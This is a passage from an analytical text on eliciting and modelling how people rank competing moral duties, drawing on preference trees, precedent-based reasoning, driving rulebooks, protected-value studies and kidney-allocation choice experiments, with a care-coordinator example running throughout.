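In a lexicographic preference tree, the first duty on which two plans differ still decides between them, but the order in which duties are compared can vary. Each node holds a duty. The program compares the two plans on the duty at the top, and the better one wins. If they tie, their shared score determines which branch to follow, and so which duty comes next.

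For example, a coordinator might always compare safety first. If the plans tie at 2 or 3 on safety, she turns to consent. If they tie at 0 or 1, she turns to punctuality, because a late carer would leave the client at risk for longer. No single ranking describes her choices, because the order of consent and punctuality depends on how safe the plans are.

Facts about the client can go into the tree in the same way. For example, the top node can check whether she can decide for herself. Both plans concern the same client, so they always tie at this node. It therefore only determines which ranking applies, one for clients who can decide for themselves or another for those who can't.

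Trees can rank duties differently in different circumstances, but they handle the severity of a breach poorly. The comparison ends at the first node where two plans differ on the duty, however small the difference and however badly the winner does on everything else. To treat ignoring a refusal as worse than a slight loss of safety, the designer would have to split safety into levels and give each its own node.

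The greedy procedure for a single ranking needs only one change to learn a tree. After placing each duty, it groups the undecided answers by the score the two plans share on that duty, then continues separately within each group. The analyst has to keep the original scores, because the differences between the plans' scores don't show which branch an answer belongs to.

If any tree fits all the answers, this procedure finds one, for much the same reason as before, but the tree may be needlessly large. Facts about the client never count against a plan, so any of them can go at the top of the tree. A carelessly written program could fit the answers perfectly by splitting them by age, postcode and day of the week until each group held a single answer.

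### Priorities drawn from past decisions

Courts build up priorities without writing out a ranking. The philosopher John Horty's reason model explains how their past decisions constrain later ones. In the model, a case is a set of factors, each favouring one side. A decision has an outcome and a reason, a set of factors on the winning side that the judge considers sufficient for that outcome. The decision ranks that reason above every combination of the losing side's factors. Later decisions must not imply the opposite priority.

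A coordinator could build a record in the same way. Suppose a client has refused the only carer trained to lift her, and the coordinator has to decide whether to send that carer anyway.

1. The client has dementia, is unsteady and has recently had a fall. The coordinator sends the carer and cites the fall. From now on, a recent fall outranks a refusal.
2. Another client has also had a recent fall but can decide for herself. Nothing on the losing side of the first case corresponds to that ability, so the coordinator is free to decide either way. She respects the refusal, citing both the refusal and the client's ability to decide. Together, these now outrank a recent fall.
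3. A third client has dementia, is unsteady, has had a recent fall and refuses the carer. Respecting her refusal would rank it above everything on the other side, including the fall, which contradicts the first decision. The coordinator has to send the carer.

The reason she gives for each decision determines which later cases it binds. If she had cited the fall and the unsteadiness together in the first case, that decision would bind her only when a client has both. Each decision therefore gives the model more information than the choice alone would, but the model relies on people to give their real reasons, and the kidney interviews suggest that they may not always do so. The basic model also treats a factor as either present or absent, so it handles degrees of severity poorly.

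*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies a related logic of Horty's to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The thesis develops and tests a design that *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed without experiments. In a small simulated world, the program must deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. If it steps where someone is standing on the bridge, it may push that person into the water. People can also fall in by themselves, and they drown unless the program pulls them out.

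The program uses rules that link a fact to a duty. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push anyone off, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. When the program can't meet both duties, it follows the rule with the higher priority, or picks one at random if neither has priority. A moral judge, who could be a person or a group, watches what the program does. If the program breaches a duty, the judge names that duty and the reason for it. The program adds the rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had just acted on. It needs only one correction to learn that rescuing someone outranks not pushing someone.

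In the main experiment, the judge was a program with a fixed order of duties that put rescue first. After the learner had practised for 100 runs with the judge's feedback, Dargasz tested it in 1,000 runs. The learner delivered the parcel every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. The duty to rescue conflicted with the duty not to push people off the bridge in 44 runs, and the learner pushed someone off the same number of times. So it learned and followed the judge's order, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would learn from people, who may be inconsistent.

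Dargasz uses the simpler version of Horty's logic, in which the order of the rules is the same in every case and the facts determine only which rules apply. Horty also has a version in which reasons can change the priorities themselves. The fixed order is a drawback in a variant where a person in the water has a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The learner usually arrived too late but still put rescue first. Dargasz accepts that such odds might reasonably change the priority.

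The learning procedure also adds each new priority without checking it against the earlier ones. A judge might put rescue first for a struggling child, but not for a strong swimmer close to the bank. The learner would then have two rules that each outrank the other. Under the reason model, the second decision would be inconsistent with the first unless the judge recorded how the swimmer's case differed, which is the information the learner needs.

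### Rulebooks for driving

Engineers who work on self-driving cars often write the priorities down themselves and then check them against human judgements. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, in which some pairs of rules can be unranked or tied. One route beats another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If a route does better on one rule and worse on another, and neither rule outranks the other, the rulebook may not determine which route is better.

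*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules from earlier work, including rules on collisions, lane keeping, speed and comfort. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ partial orders, far too many to search or explain, so the paper sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups. A designer can then adapt the rulebook by moving whole groups. For instance, the designer might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, or give more priority to keeping distance for a car with weak brakes.

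The paper also describes a way to learn the order of the groups from human choices. A program starts with a default order and tries swapping each pair of groups. It keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the choices, then repeats until no swap helps.

Chang and colleagues tested the rulebook on an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, in which people had compared several possible routes for a car, two at a time. For each pair, the researchers estimated from all the votes which route people preferred overall. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because the data didn't support them. The default order put rules that directly affect safety first, followed by rules on keeping to the road layout, safety margins, predictability to others, and precautions.

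| Method | Agreement with the overall human preference |
|---|---|
| One rulebook, with an order fixed in advance | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook, with its thresholds tuned | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| A separate order for each scenario, swapping only neighbouring groups | 85.1% |
| A separate order for each scenario, swapping any groups | 86.0% |

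The fixed rulebook did about as well as the two statistical models, which had to learn from the dataset. Chang and colleagues note that, in the study that collected the data, the median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84 per cent of the time. They attribute much of the rulebook's 20 per cent shortfall to this variation between people. That is probably part of the explanation, but a good model could match the overall preference more often than a typical annotator does, because individual quirks tend to cancel out in it. Some of the shortfall may well come from missing or badly measured rules.

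Chang and colleagues take the higher figures for separate orders as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. But they describe no separate test data for this step, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With the top group fixed, the other four can be ordered in 24 ways, and the program picked the order that best fit the answers in each scenario. If a scenario has ten pairs of routes, two orders differ on only three of them, and people's preferences on those three are pure chance, then picking whichever order fits better matches an average of 0.75 more pairs than an order chosen in advance. That gain of 7.5 percentage points is larger than the improvement in the table, even though context has no effect in this example.

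One scenario does suggest a real effect. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default rulebook favours swerving or changing lanes to keep a distance from them. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The program could match their preference by ranking predictability above safety margins in this scenario. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't blame the car when the pedestrians close the gap. If so, the order of the rules hasn't changed, and the distance rule should count only the breaches that the car causes.

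The way engineers measure a rule can also change which rule decides a case without changing the verdict. Chang and colleagues tried a different way of classifying nearby vehicles as in front, to the left or to the right. The rulebook's preference changed for only 23 pairs of routes, but the rule that decided the preference changed 251 times. Agreement with people rose from 81.0 to 81.6 per cent. Two versions of a rulebook can therefore predict people's choices almost equally well but explain them quite differently.

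### The objection that conditional rankings can fit anything

A model that can change its ranking of duties from case to case can fit any inconsistent set of answers. In the earlier example, two of the coordinator's four answers contradicted each other. If one of those two concerned a client with dementia and the other did not, a tree that splits on dementia fits all four. But if the coordinator gave one on a Monday and the other on a Thursday, a tree that splits on the day of the week fits them just as well.

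The other representations have the same freedom. A rulebook can have a new order for every scenario, and someone following the reason model can avoid a precedent by finding a new factor. GenEth resolves contradictions by adding duties. The ethicist wanted the system to notify the overseer when a patient didn't respond to the reminder at all. But the scores were the same as in the earlier case of a small benefit, where the system should not notify the overseer. The ethicist resolved the contradiction by adding a duty to maximise interaction with the patient.

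It is easy to underestimate how often an irrelevant fact will seem to explain someone's answers. Suppose an agency asks about the same conflict for five clients, gets mixed answers, and has 20 yes-or-no facts on file about each client. If the facts have nothing to do with the answers and each is like a coin toss, any one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the pattern perfectly in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

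1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72.

With ten clients, it falls to about 4 per cent. So an agency that looks for a condition after seeing a few answers will probably find one, and should not trust that condition until it has predicted some new answers.

The ethicist's new duty can be defended as more than arbitrary, since a silent patient may be ill or confused and so differs from one who refuses. But people are good at finding plausible reasons after the event. GenEth's search for the most general clauses that fit also counts in its favour. If the training cases contain only differences of +2 and −2 on a duty, the clauses will cover smaller differences too. General clauses bring their own risks, though, as the two clauses on lanes and harm showed.

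The reason model handles this better, because avoiding a precedent commits the decision-maker in later cases. A coordinator who respects a refusal because the client can decide for herself must treat similar clients the same way later, or find another factor that distinguishes them. If she had cited the day of the week instead, she would be committed to overriding refusals on Mondays, which would soon look absurd. This works only if someone checks each new decision against the record.

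An agency can also limit how much the ranking may vary. Under the earlier guarantee for randomly drawn questions, the number of answers needed depends on how many models the analyst is willing to consider:

| What the analyst allows, with five duties | Possible models | Answers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | 120 | 78 |
| One named fact may swap one pair of neighbouring duties | 600 | 94 |
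| A separate ranking for each combination of three yes-or-no facts | 120⁸ | 413 |
| Any preference tree over duties scored from 0 to 3 | about 10³⁰ | 721 |

Letting the ranking depend on one well-chosen fact requires few extra answers, but letting it vary freely from case to case requires far more than most stakeholders will give. The analyst has to name the fact before looking at the answers, because searching through 20 facts means considering many more models. It makes sense to start with one ranking and ask stakeholders which facts they think should change it. The analyst can then test each suggestion with clients who differ only in that fact.

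Dargasz guards against overfitting differently, by having the judge set the priorities. For comparison, Dargasz also trained a learner on a single weighted reward. In the same simulation, this learner waited for the bridge to clear and then rescued the person in the water, so nobody drowned or was pushed. The learner guided by reasons pushed people off the bridge to get there sooner. Dargasz nevertheless argues that the weighted learner had learned the wrong lesson. The simulation always left enough time to wait, and the learner relied on that, although it could not observe the time left and might have too little elsewhere.

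That criticism seems right, but the time available for a rescue is clearly relevant to whether pushing someone is justified. A judge who ignores it will teach too rigid a ranking, just as the weighted learner's policy was too closely tied to one setting. The better solution is to let the priority depend on how much time is left, provided the program can estimate that time in each new case.

Sometimes a condition predicts well only because it correlates with a missing fact, as may have happened with the pedestrians. Suppose a coordinator reliably puts punctuality above consent on Mondays and consent above punctuality on other days, and her new answers fit the pattern. The Monday clients may need insulin at a fixed time, so that a late visit endangers them. Her ranking would then be the same all week, with safety at the top, and the error would be in the safety score, which leaves out the effects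 of delay. Correcting the score is better than adding a rule for Mondays, because with only the rule, the planner would get it wrong when one of those clients moved to a Thursday.

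## Telling strict priority from heavy weighting

A coordinator who always takes the safer plan may give safety strict priority or only weigh it heavily. Her answers usually fit both explanations. For example, her three consistent answers fit a strict ranking of safety, then consent, then punctuality, but they also fit a weighted sum with weights of 10, 4 and 1, because the plan she chose gets the higher total each time.

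| Answer | Differences on safety, consent and punctuality | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, −2, −1) | 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | (0, +1, −3) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 3 | (+1, 0, −3) | 10 − 3 = 7 |

To tell the two rules apart, the analyst can ask the coordinator to choose between two plans that differ by (+1, −3, 0), such as (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 2). Under strict priority, the coordinator chooses the first plan because it is safer. The weighted sum of the differences is 10 − 12 = −2, which favours the second.

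Random questions seldom distinguish strict priority from heavy weighting. If scores are spread evenly and independently, the two rules favour opposite plans in only 90 of the 4,096 possible pairs, or about one in 46. Even if the coordinator followed the strict ranking, the weights would predict about 97 per cent of her choices, so high predictive accuracy is weak evidence about which rule she uses.

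### Building the hardest question

The separating question is one case of a general recipe. Take the smallest gain on the higher duty that the person would notice, *g*, and set it against the largest possible loss on every lower duty, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on. A weighted sum favours the plan that is better on the higher duty only if

*w*₁*g* > *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + …

On the planner's scales, the hardest question about safety is (+1, −3, −3), where the safer plan is one point better on safety but three points worse on each of the other two duties. If the coordinator takes the safer plan, the weight on safety must exceed three times the sum of the weights on consent and punctuality. Answer 2 already shows that the weight on consent exceeds three times the weight on punctuality. Any positive weights that meet both conditions, such as the earlier 16, 4 and 1, rank the 64 plans exactly as the strict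 rule does, so the analyst can stop asking questions.

This shortcut assumes that every point on a duty counts equally, which may be wrong. A fall in safety from 1 to 0 could matter far more to her than a fall from 3 to 2. With 15 questions the analyst can drop the assumption. Three of them set the worst plan at one safety score against the best plan at the score below:

- (1, 0, 0) against (0, 3, 3)
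- (2, 0, 0) against (1, 3, 3)
- (3, 0, 0) against (2, 3, 3)

The other 12 do the same for consent at each of the four safety scores, for instance (2, 1, 0) against (2, 0, 3). If she takes the first plan in all 15 pairs, the full order of the 64 plans follows. This assumes only that she prefers a plan that is better on one duty and no worse on the others, and that her preferences don't form a cycle.

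If she takes the less safe plan in one of the first three pairs, either she doesn't put safety strictly first or she made a slip. The analyst can check for slips by asking about the same conflict for five different clients. Someone who puts safety strictly first but slips one time in ten has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking the less safe plan for at least four of the five clients.

Even if she reliably chooses the less safe plan, she may not be weighing the duties, because one point of safety may fall below her threshold. The analyst can test this by keeping the safety difference at one point and reducing the other plan's advantage to one point of consent. She will still choose the plan that is better on consent if she ignores small differences in safety, but may well return to the safer plan if she weighs the duties. The example doesn't need this test, because she acted on one point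 of safety in Answer 1.

### Why no finite list of answers proves strictness

When scores are continuous, such as minutes late, another question can always test the ranking harder by setting a smaller gain on a higher duty against the same loss on a lower one. Any finite list of answers that fits a strict ranking also fits some weighted sum. To construct the weights, let *g* be the smallest nonzero difference on any duty in the answers, and *L* the largest. Give the lowest duty a weight of 1, and each higher duty *M* = 1 + *L*/*g* times the weight of the one below it.

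1. In each answer, the duty that decides it has some weight *W* and adds at least *gW* to the chosen plan's lead.
2. The duties below it have weights *W*/*M*, *W*/*M*² and so on. These add up to less than *W*/(*M* − 1), which equals *gW*/*L*.
3. Each of those duties counts against the chosen plan by at most *L* points, so together they take away less than *gW*, and the chosen plan stays ahead.

In the coordinator's three answers, the smallest difference is 1 and the largest is 3, so *M* is 4 and the weights are 16, 4 and 1.

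Suppose she refuses an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of a fall to spare a client an hour's wait. Any rule that counts this risk as worse than 60 minutes of delay explains her refusal. If she also refuses an extra 1-in-10,000 risk for the same hour, the 1-in-1,000 risk must count for more than 600 minutes. Each refusal raises the minimum weight without making it infinite, whereas one reliable trade would show that the priority isn't strict. The claim that no benefit could outweigh 65 days of need for a liver also goes beyond the evidence, because it extends a fitted formula to benefits of any size. This matters if an optimiser proposes plans outside the range the questions covered.

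### Duties that people call absolute

Many people say outright that they would never trade away some duties. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade for anything else, particularly money, and proposed that these come from rules about actions rather than from concern about outcomes alone. For example, someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees. Similarly, a coordinator might refuse to send an unwanted carer herself but tolerate a plan that leaves a colleague to do it. A consent score that records only whether someone overrode the client's refusal misses who did it, which matters to the coordinator.

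Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold these values. They ran seven experiments, each with 46 to 63 people, mostly students. In the first, an interviewer read out 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with lead pipes. The students said whether each was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They chose "never" 57 per cent of the time. Baron and Leshner then challenged such refusals in several ways.

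| Challenge | How far refusals gave way |
|---|---|
| Think of a benefit that would justify the action (50 students) | They found one for 53% of their refusals but withdrew only 10% of all refusals |
| The same, with more answer options (44 people) | They found an exception for 34% of refusals and withdrew 40% of those |
| The same, for half of each person's items | Refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged items and went from 46% to 47% on the rest |
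| Choose between cuts to two protected government programmes | They put one programme first in 53% of conflicts and preferred to cut some from both in 35% |
| Approve a new wheat that carries a risk of harm, with the benefit certain | Approval was 7.5% at a risk of 1 in 10 and 43% at a risk of 1 in 10 million |
| Accept a 1-in-10-million chance of a single harmful event | They accepted it more than half the time |

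Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The first three rows support this less well than the last two, because most refusals did not change when people were asked directly to think of exceptions.

Many of the exceptions also don't count against a strict ranking. In the fourth experiment, people withdrew 17 of the 51 refusals that were challenged. In 20 of the 51 cases, the exception was a trade in kind, such as losing some lives to save more, which a rule that puts lives strictly first allows. People named a different kind of benefit in only nine cases. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that earlier questions about saving more of the same thing may have prompted the trades in kind. An agency should therefore ask the coordinator what she would accept in exchange for safety, not only whether she can imagine an exception.

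The wheat experiment is stronger evidence of weighing. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, approval of the wheat was 43 per cent when the benefit was certain and only 13 per cent when it had a 1-in-10 chance. Some people therefore seem to have weighed the benefit against a harm they had called unacceptable. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat a tiny probability as zero, which would be a strict priority with a threshold. But people who ignored the risk should have approved the wheat for even a modest chance of benefit, unless they also dismissed a 10 per cent chance.

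When two protected values conflict, they can't each have strict priority over the other. Anyone who ranked one programme strictly above another would protect it completely before spending anything on the lower one, so preferring to cut some from both is closer to weighing. In 23 per cent of conflicts between two protected values, people said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when neither value was protected. A coordinator who doesn't believe that safety and consent ever really clash may not have decided which comes first.

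The order of the questions mattered too. In the last experiment, people who rated specific risks before stating their values accepted harm to protected values 36 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who stated their values first, perhaps because the latter were trying to be consistent. An agency that asks coordinators to name their absolute duties before showing them any plans may get answers that look stricter than if it had shown the plans first.

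### Refusing the comparison itself

People may also refuse a trade because they object to being asked. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not even compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off, such as buying human organs, puts a price on such a value. In the first two experiments, people reacted to these trade-offs with moral outrage and with what the paper calls moral cleansing, reaffirming their commitment to the value after thinking about giving it up. Tetlock and colleagues caution that people's choices may not match the infinite weight that a community declares.

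Whether people accept a trade can depend on how it is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when it is redescribed as a routine trade or a tragic one, in which two sacred values conflict. For example, a coordinator might be offended by a suggestion to use a riskier lift to fit in two more visits, but consider the same lift if it let a carer reach another client in time for her insulin. Her refusal in the first case would show that she won't trade safety for the task objective, but not that safety has strict priority over another duty.

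Such redescription affects some people more than others. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* described outcomes in environmental scenarios either positively or negatively, and found that the wording swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. The two results are compatible, because calling a trade tragic changes what is at stake, whereas switching between positive and negative wording leaves the trade the same. The method of asking can also matter. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* used two methods to test whether people with protected values care less about amounts, and reproduced the earlier finding with one of them. It is safer to present a conflict in more than one format before calling a priority strict.

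### Priorities that the questionnaire creates

Stated-choice surveys, which economists use to learn how people value things like travel time, often produce answers that look lexicographic. A respondent who chooses the cheapest route every time may really put cost first, but three features of the survey can produce the same pattern.

- **Too narrow a range.** Suppose a coordinator regards a 1 per cent risk of a fall as equal to 30 minutes of delay. If the plans differ by 1 per cent in risk and never by more than 15 minutes in lateness, she will take the safer plan every time.
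- **Simplification.** If each screen shows ten facts, she may decide on one of them to save effort, even though she would weigh several in a real case.
- **Haste.** She may read only the first line of each plan. If safety always comes first on the screen, she will seem to rank it first.

Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, looked for the effects of a narrow range and of heavy weights in three travel surveys. They compared the answers of people who always followed one attribute with how important those people said it was. This check helps to spot hasty answers, because someone who always follows an attribute she calls unimportant is probably not expressing a priority. It can't distinguish a heavy weight from a strict priority, because she would call the attribute important in either case. Wider ranges are more useful for telling them apart, and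 some people start to trade when a follow-up question offers them more in return.

The easiest test for haste is to change the layout. If the coordinator's apparent priority shifts from safety to punctuality when punctuality is listed first on the screen, the analyst should discard that apparent priority. To test for simplification, the analyst can repeat a few conflicts showing only the two relevant facts and ask the coordinator to explain each choice.

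Some survey researchers recommend deleting lexicographic answers. Rouwendal and de Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, question that advice. Many of their respondents were inconsistent, apparently through occasional mistakes, and a large number of the consistent ones answered lexicographically. Deleting those answers would remove the pattern an agency wants to find. Different people may also use different rules, so one coordinator's willingness to trade is no evidence that her colleagues would trade too. Van de Kaa (2017) explored this possibility in *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, using two Dutch surveys on the value of travel time.

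### Counting the duties on each side

A person who only counts duties can also appear to give one of them strict priority. She chooses the plan that is better on more duties, ignoring by how much. In the usual conflict question only two duties differ, so the count is always one against one. If she breaks ties in favour of safety, her answers to every conflict between safety and one other duty will be the same as if safety had strict priority.

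Setting safety against two duties at once shows whether a coordinator is counting duties. The table shows which plan each of four coordinators would take, with differences given in favour of the safer plan.

| Rule | (+1, −1, 0) | (+1, −3, 0) | (+1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | Safer | Safer | Safer |
| Weights 10, 4 and 1 | Safer | Other | Safer |
| Safety first, ignoring differences below two points | Other | Other | Other |
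| Counting, with ties going to safety | Safer | Safer | Other |

The last pattern could also come from unusual weights, such as 4, 1 and 4. If she takes the safer plan when asked about (+1, 0, −3), her choice rules those weights out. The original coordinator isn't just counting the duties on each side, because in answer 1 she put safety ahead of consent and punctuality together.

### Learning how people simplify each feature

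Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, separate some of these rules by fitting choices in two stages. The first stage learns how a person edits each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some". The second combines the edited values by a fixed rule. In their probabilistic version, the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

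σ(*h*₁(*a*₁) − *h*₁(*b*₁) + *h*₂(*a*₂) − *h*₂(*b*₂) + …),

where σ is the logistic function and each *h*ᵢ is a curve or set of steps learned from the answers. The curve for one feature may also depend on the value of another.

Cousins and colleagues derive this kind of formula from assumptions about choice. For example, swapping the two options on the screen should not change the decision, and the combined effect of changing two features should follow from the effects of changing each separately. If every *h*ᵢ is a straight line, the model reduces to logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with noise.

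After fitting the curves, the analyst can apply the earlier inequality to them. Suppose safety adds 5 points from score 0 to 1, another 5 from 1 to 2, and only 1 from 2 to 3, while consent adds at most 3 points and punctuality at most 1. Each of the first two safety steps is worth more than the other duties' combined 4 points, and the last step is worth less. Safety therefore has priority up to a score of 2 and an ordinary weight above it. If each duty's curve has a single step and all the steps are equal, the person is probably counting how many duties each option meets.

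Cousins and colleagues tested the models on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They also simulated five people, each making 1,000 choices by following rules described in the kidney interviews. They fitted the models to each person separately, using 70 per cent of that person's choices, and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
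|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people's choices, the two-stage model was barely more accurate than logistic regression, and the gap was much smaller than the variation between participants. Its lead was clearer on simulated people, but this is less impressive because Cousins and colleagues gave them the kinds of thresholds and point systems that the model can represent.

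The two-stage model is more useful for describing how someone decides. For one participant in the first study, having one dependant instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and life gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression showed neither pattern, though it was nearly as accurate for this participant (76 per cent, compared with 78 for the two-stage model).

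One simulated person gave a patient a point for having dependants, a point for waiting more than six years, and a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, with random noise added to the totals. The model recovered the steps at one dependant and six years. The point for life-years is harder to represent because it depends on the other patient. If gaining 10 years beats 5 by one point, and 15 beats 10 by one point, then any additive score must make 15 beat 5 by two points, but counting awards only one. The model can therefore detect counting if the person has first reduced each feature to two levels, but it can only approximate counting on finer scales, so the analyst still needs questions like (+1, −1, −1).

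The model also cannot prove that a priority is strict when scores are continuous. It gives each option a single total, and by Debreu's theorem no such total can represent strict priority on continuous scores. Even if a person's priority were perfectly strict, the model would return a very steep curve. Cousins and colleagues note that user studies have yet to test whether people understand and trust the fitted models.

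### Reporting the result

An analyst can report on each pair of neighbouring duties in the ranking as follows:

1. Write down the smallest difference on the higher duty, and the largest differences on the lower ones, that the planner could meet.
2. Ask the hardest question at each step of the higher duty. Vary the client and the layout, and repeat some questions to catch slips.
3. Add questions that would reveal a threshold or counting.
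4. If the stakeholder reliably gives up some of the higher duty, report that the priority is not strict, and describe the trade she accepted.
5. Otherwise, choose one of three labels.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Strict | The scale has a fixed number of steps, she kept to the higher duty in the hardest question at every step, and she still endorses the priority after trying to think of exceptions |
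| Strict within a stated range | She kept to the higher duty in every question, but the scale continues beyond them; give the smallest gain and the largest losses tested |
| Undetermined | Nobody asked a question hard enough to separate the rules, or her answers were mixed or changed with the layout |

A finding of strict priority applies only to the scores. If a consent score of 0 covers both a client who dislikes a carer and one who is terrified of him, the coordinator may have pictured the milder case when making every choice.

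The agency can't tell from her original three answers whether safety has strict priority, because the weights 10, 4 and 1 also fit them. If she now chooses (3, 0, 0) over (2, 3, 3), the agency can report that a plan with full marks for safety beats any plan without them. It still wouldn't know whether she would choose a plan that scores 1 on safety over one that scores 0, however much worse the first plan scored on consent.

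## Whether answers stay the same over time and across people

A coordinator who chooses the safer of two plans on Monday may choose the other on Thursday, even though the plans have not changed. Another coordinator may choose the less safe plan on both days. An analyst who questions one coordinator once will miss both the change over time and the difference between people, and will build the planner on that day's answers.

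### Ten sessions of the same choices

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people change their own answers. They recruited 30 people online for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The program swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. The analysis covers the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

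A person's stability on a pair is the share of her answers that went to the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, and stability on these was about 99 per cent in both studies. The other three were meant to be controversial. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and the hours they could work. Patient A received 53 per cent of the choices.

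In Study Two, people made their usual choice 86, 86 and 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. In Study One, only one pair divided people as much as intended, and they made their usual choice on it 90 per cent of the time. People therefore went against their usual choice on these pairs 10 to 14 per cent of the time. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, but no single pair's average is as high as 18.) Only five of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

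These figures understate how often people change their answers, because they count only the less common answer. Someone who picks patient A 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.24. The average probability for Study Two is lower, about one in five, because some participants always gave the same answer while others split their answers almost evenly.

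### Why people change their answers

Careless clicking seems to explain little of this. In Study Two, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Haste doesn't explain it either, since stability was 93 per cent across all the repeated pairs in Study Two and 92 per cent for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people took a median of eight seconds when they went against their usual choice, compared with six when they followed it.

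Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers and used it to calculate how far apart the two patients' totals were in each pair. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was larger (correlation 0.43). Part of this correlation may be circular, because the weights were fitted to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone changes their answer to a pair, the conflicting answers pull its two fitted totals together.

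Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?* by fitting the weights without the repeated pairs, and found the same link. They used a similar design with eight features, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when several features favoured each patient.

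Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person's answers to close calls reveal the most about where she draws the line, but are also the least stable. This makes it harder to measure how a coordinator weighs two duties. But a coordinator with a strict ranking should have few close calls, since any difference she notices on the higher duty decides the matter. If she keeps wavering between safety and consent, she may be weighing them against each other, the difference in safety may be near her threshold, or she may be indifferent.

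Other moral questions produce similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Across six such dilemmas, 14 per cent of judgements moved from one side of the scale to the other, with individual dilemmas ranging from 8 to 20 per cent. A change is welcome if the person has found a good reason for it, but Rehren reports in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the shifts.

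Some people may have no ranking to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which criticises training AI systems on human feedback, argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks, and then build one from the options and cues in front of them. An analyst who repeats a question on different days may notice this, but even a steady answer may depend on how the analyst asks. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people's view of which of two actions is more moral can reverse when the task changes, even if the two tasks should give the same result.

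### How much of the change is real

The repeated pairs are only a small part of each session. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and had it predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. They then counted how often two models made the same prediction. The table gives the average agreement for random forests.

| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
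|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of a simulated person who never wavers | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated participant in Study Two follows a strict lexicographic rule. It gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer or, if they tie, to the one with more elderly dependants. It breaks any remaining ties by comparing years of life gained, then obesity, then working hours. It saw the same pairs as the real participants and applied its rule without error, yet models fitted to its different sessions disagreed on 11.4 per cent of pairs. That disagreement comes from the fitting, because 60 answers are too few to identify even a perfectly consistent rule.

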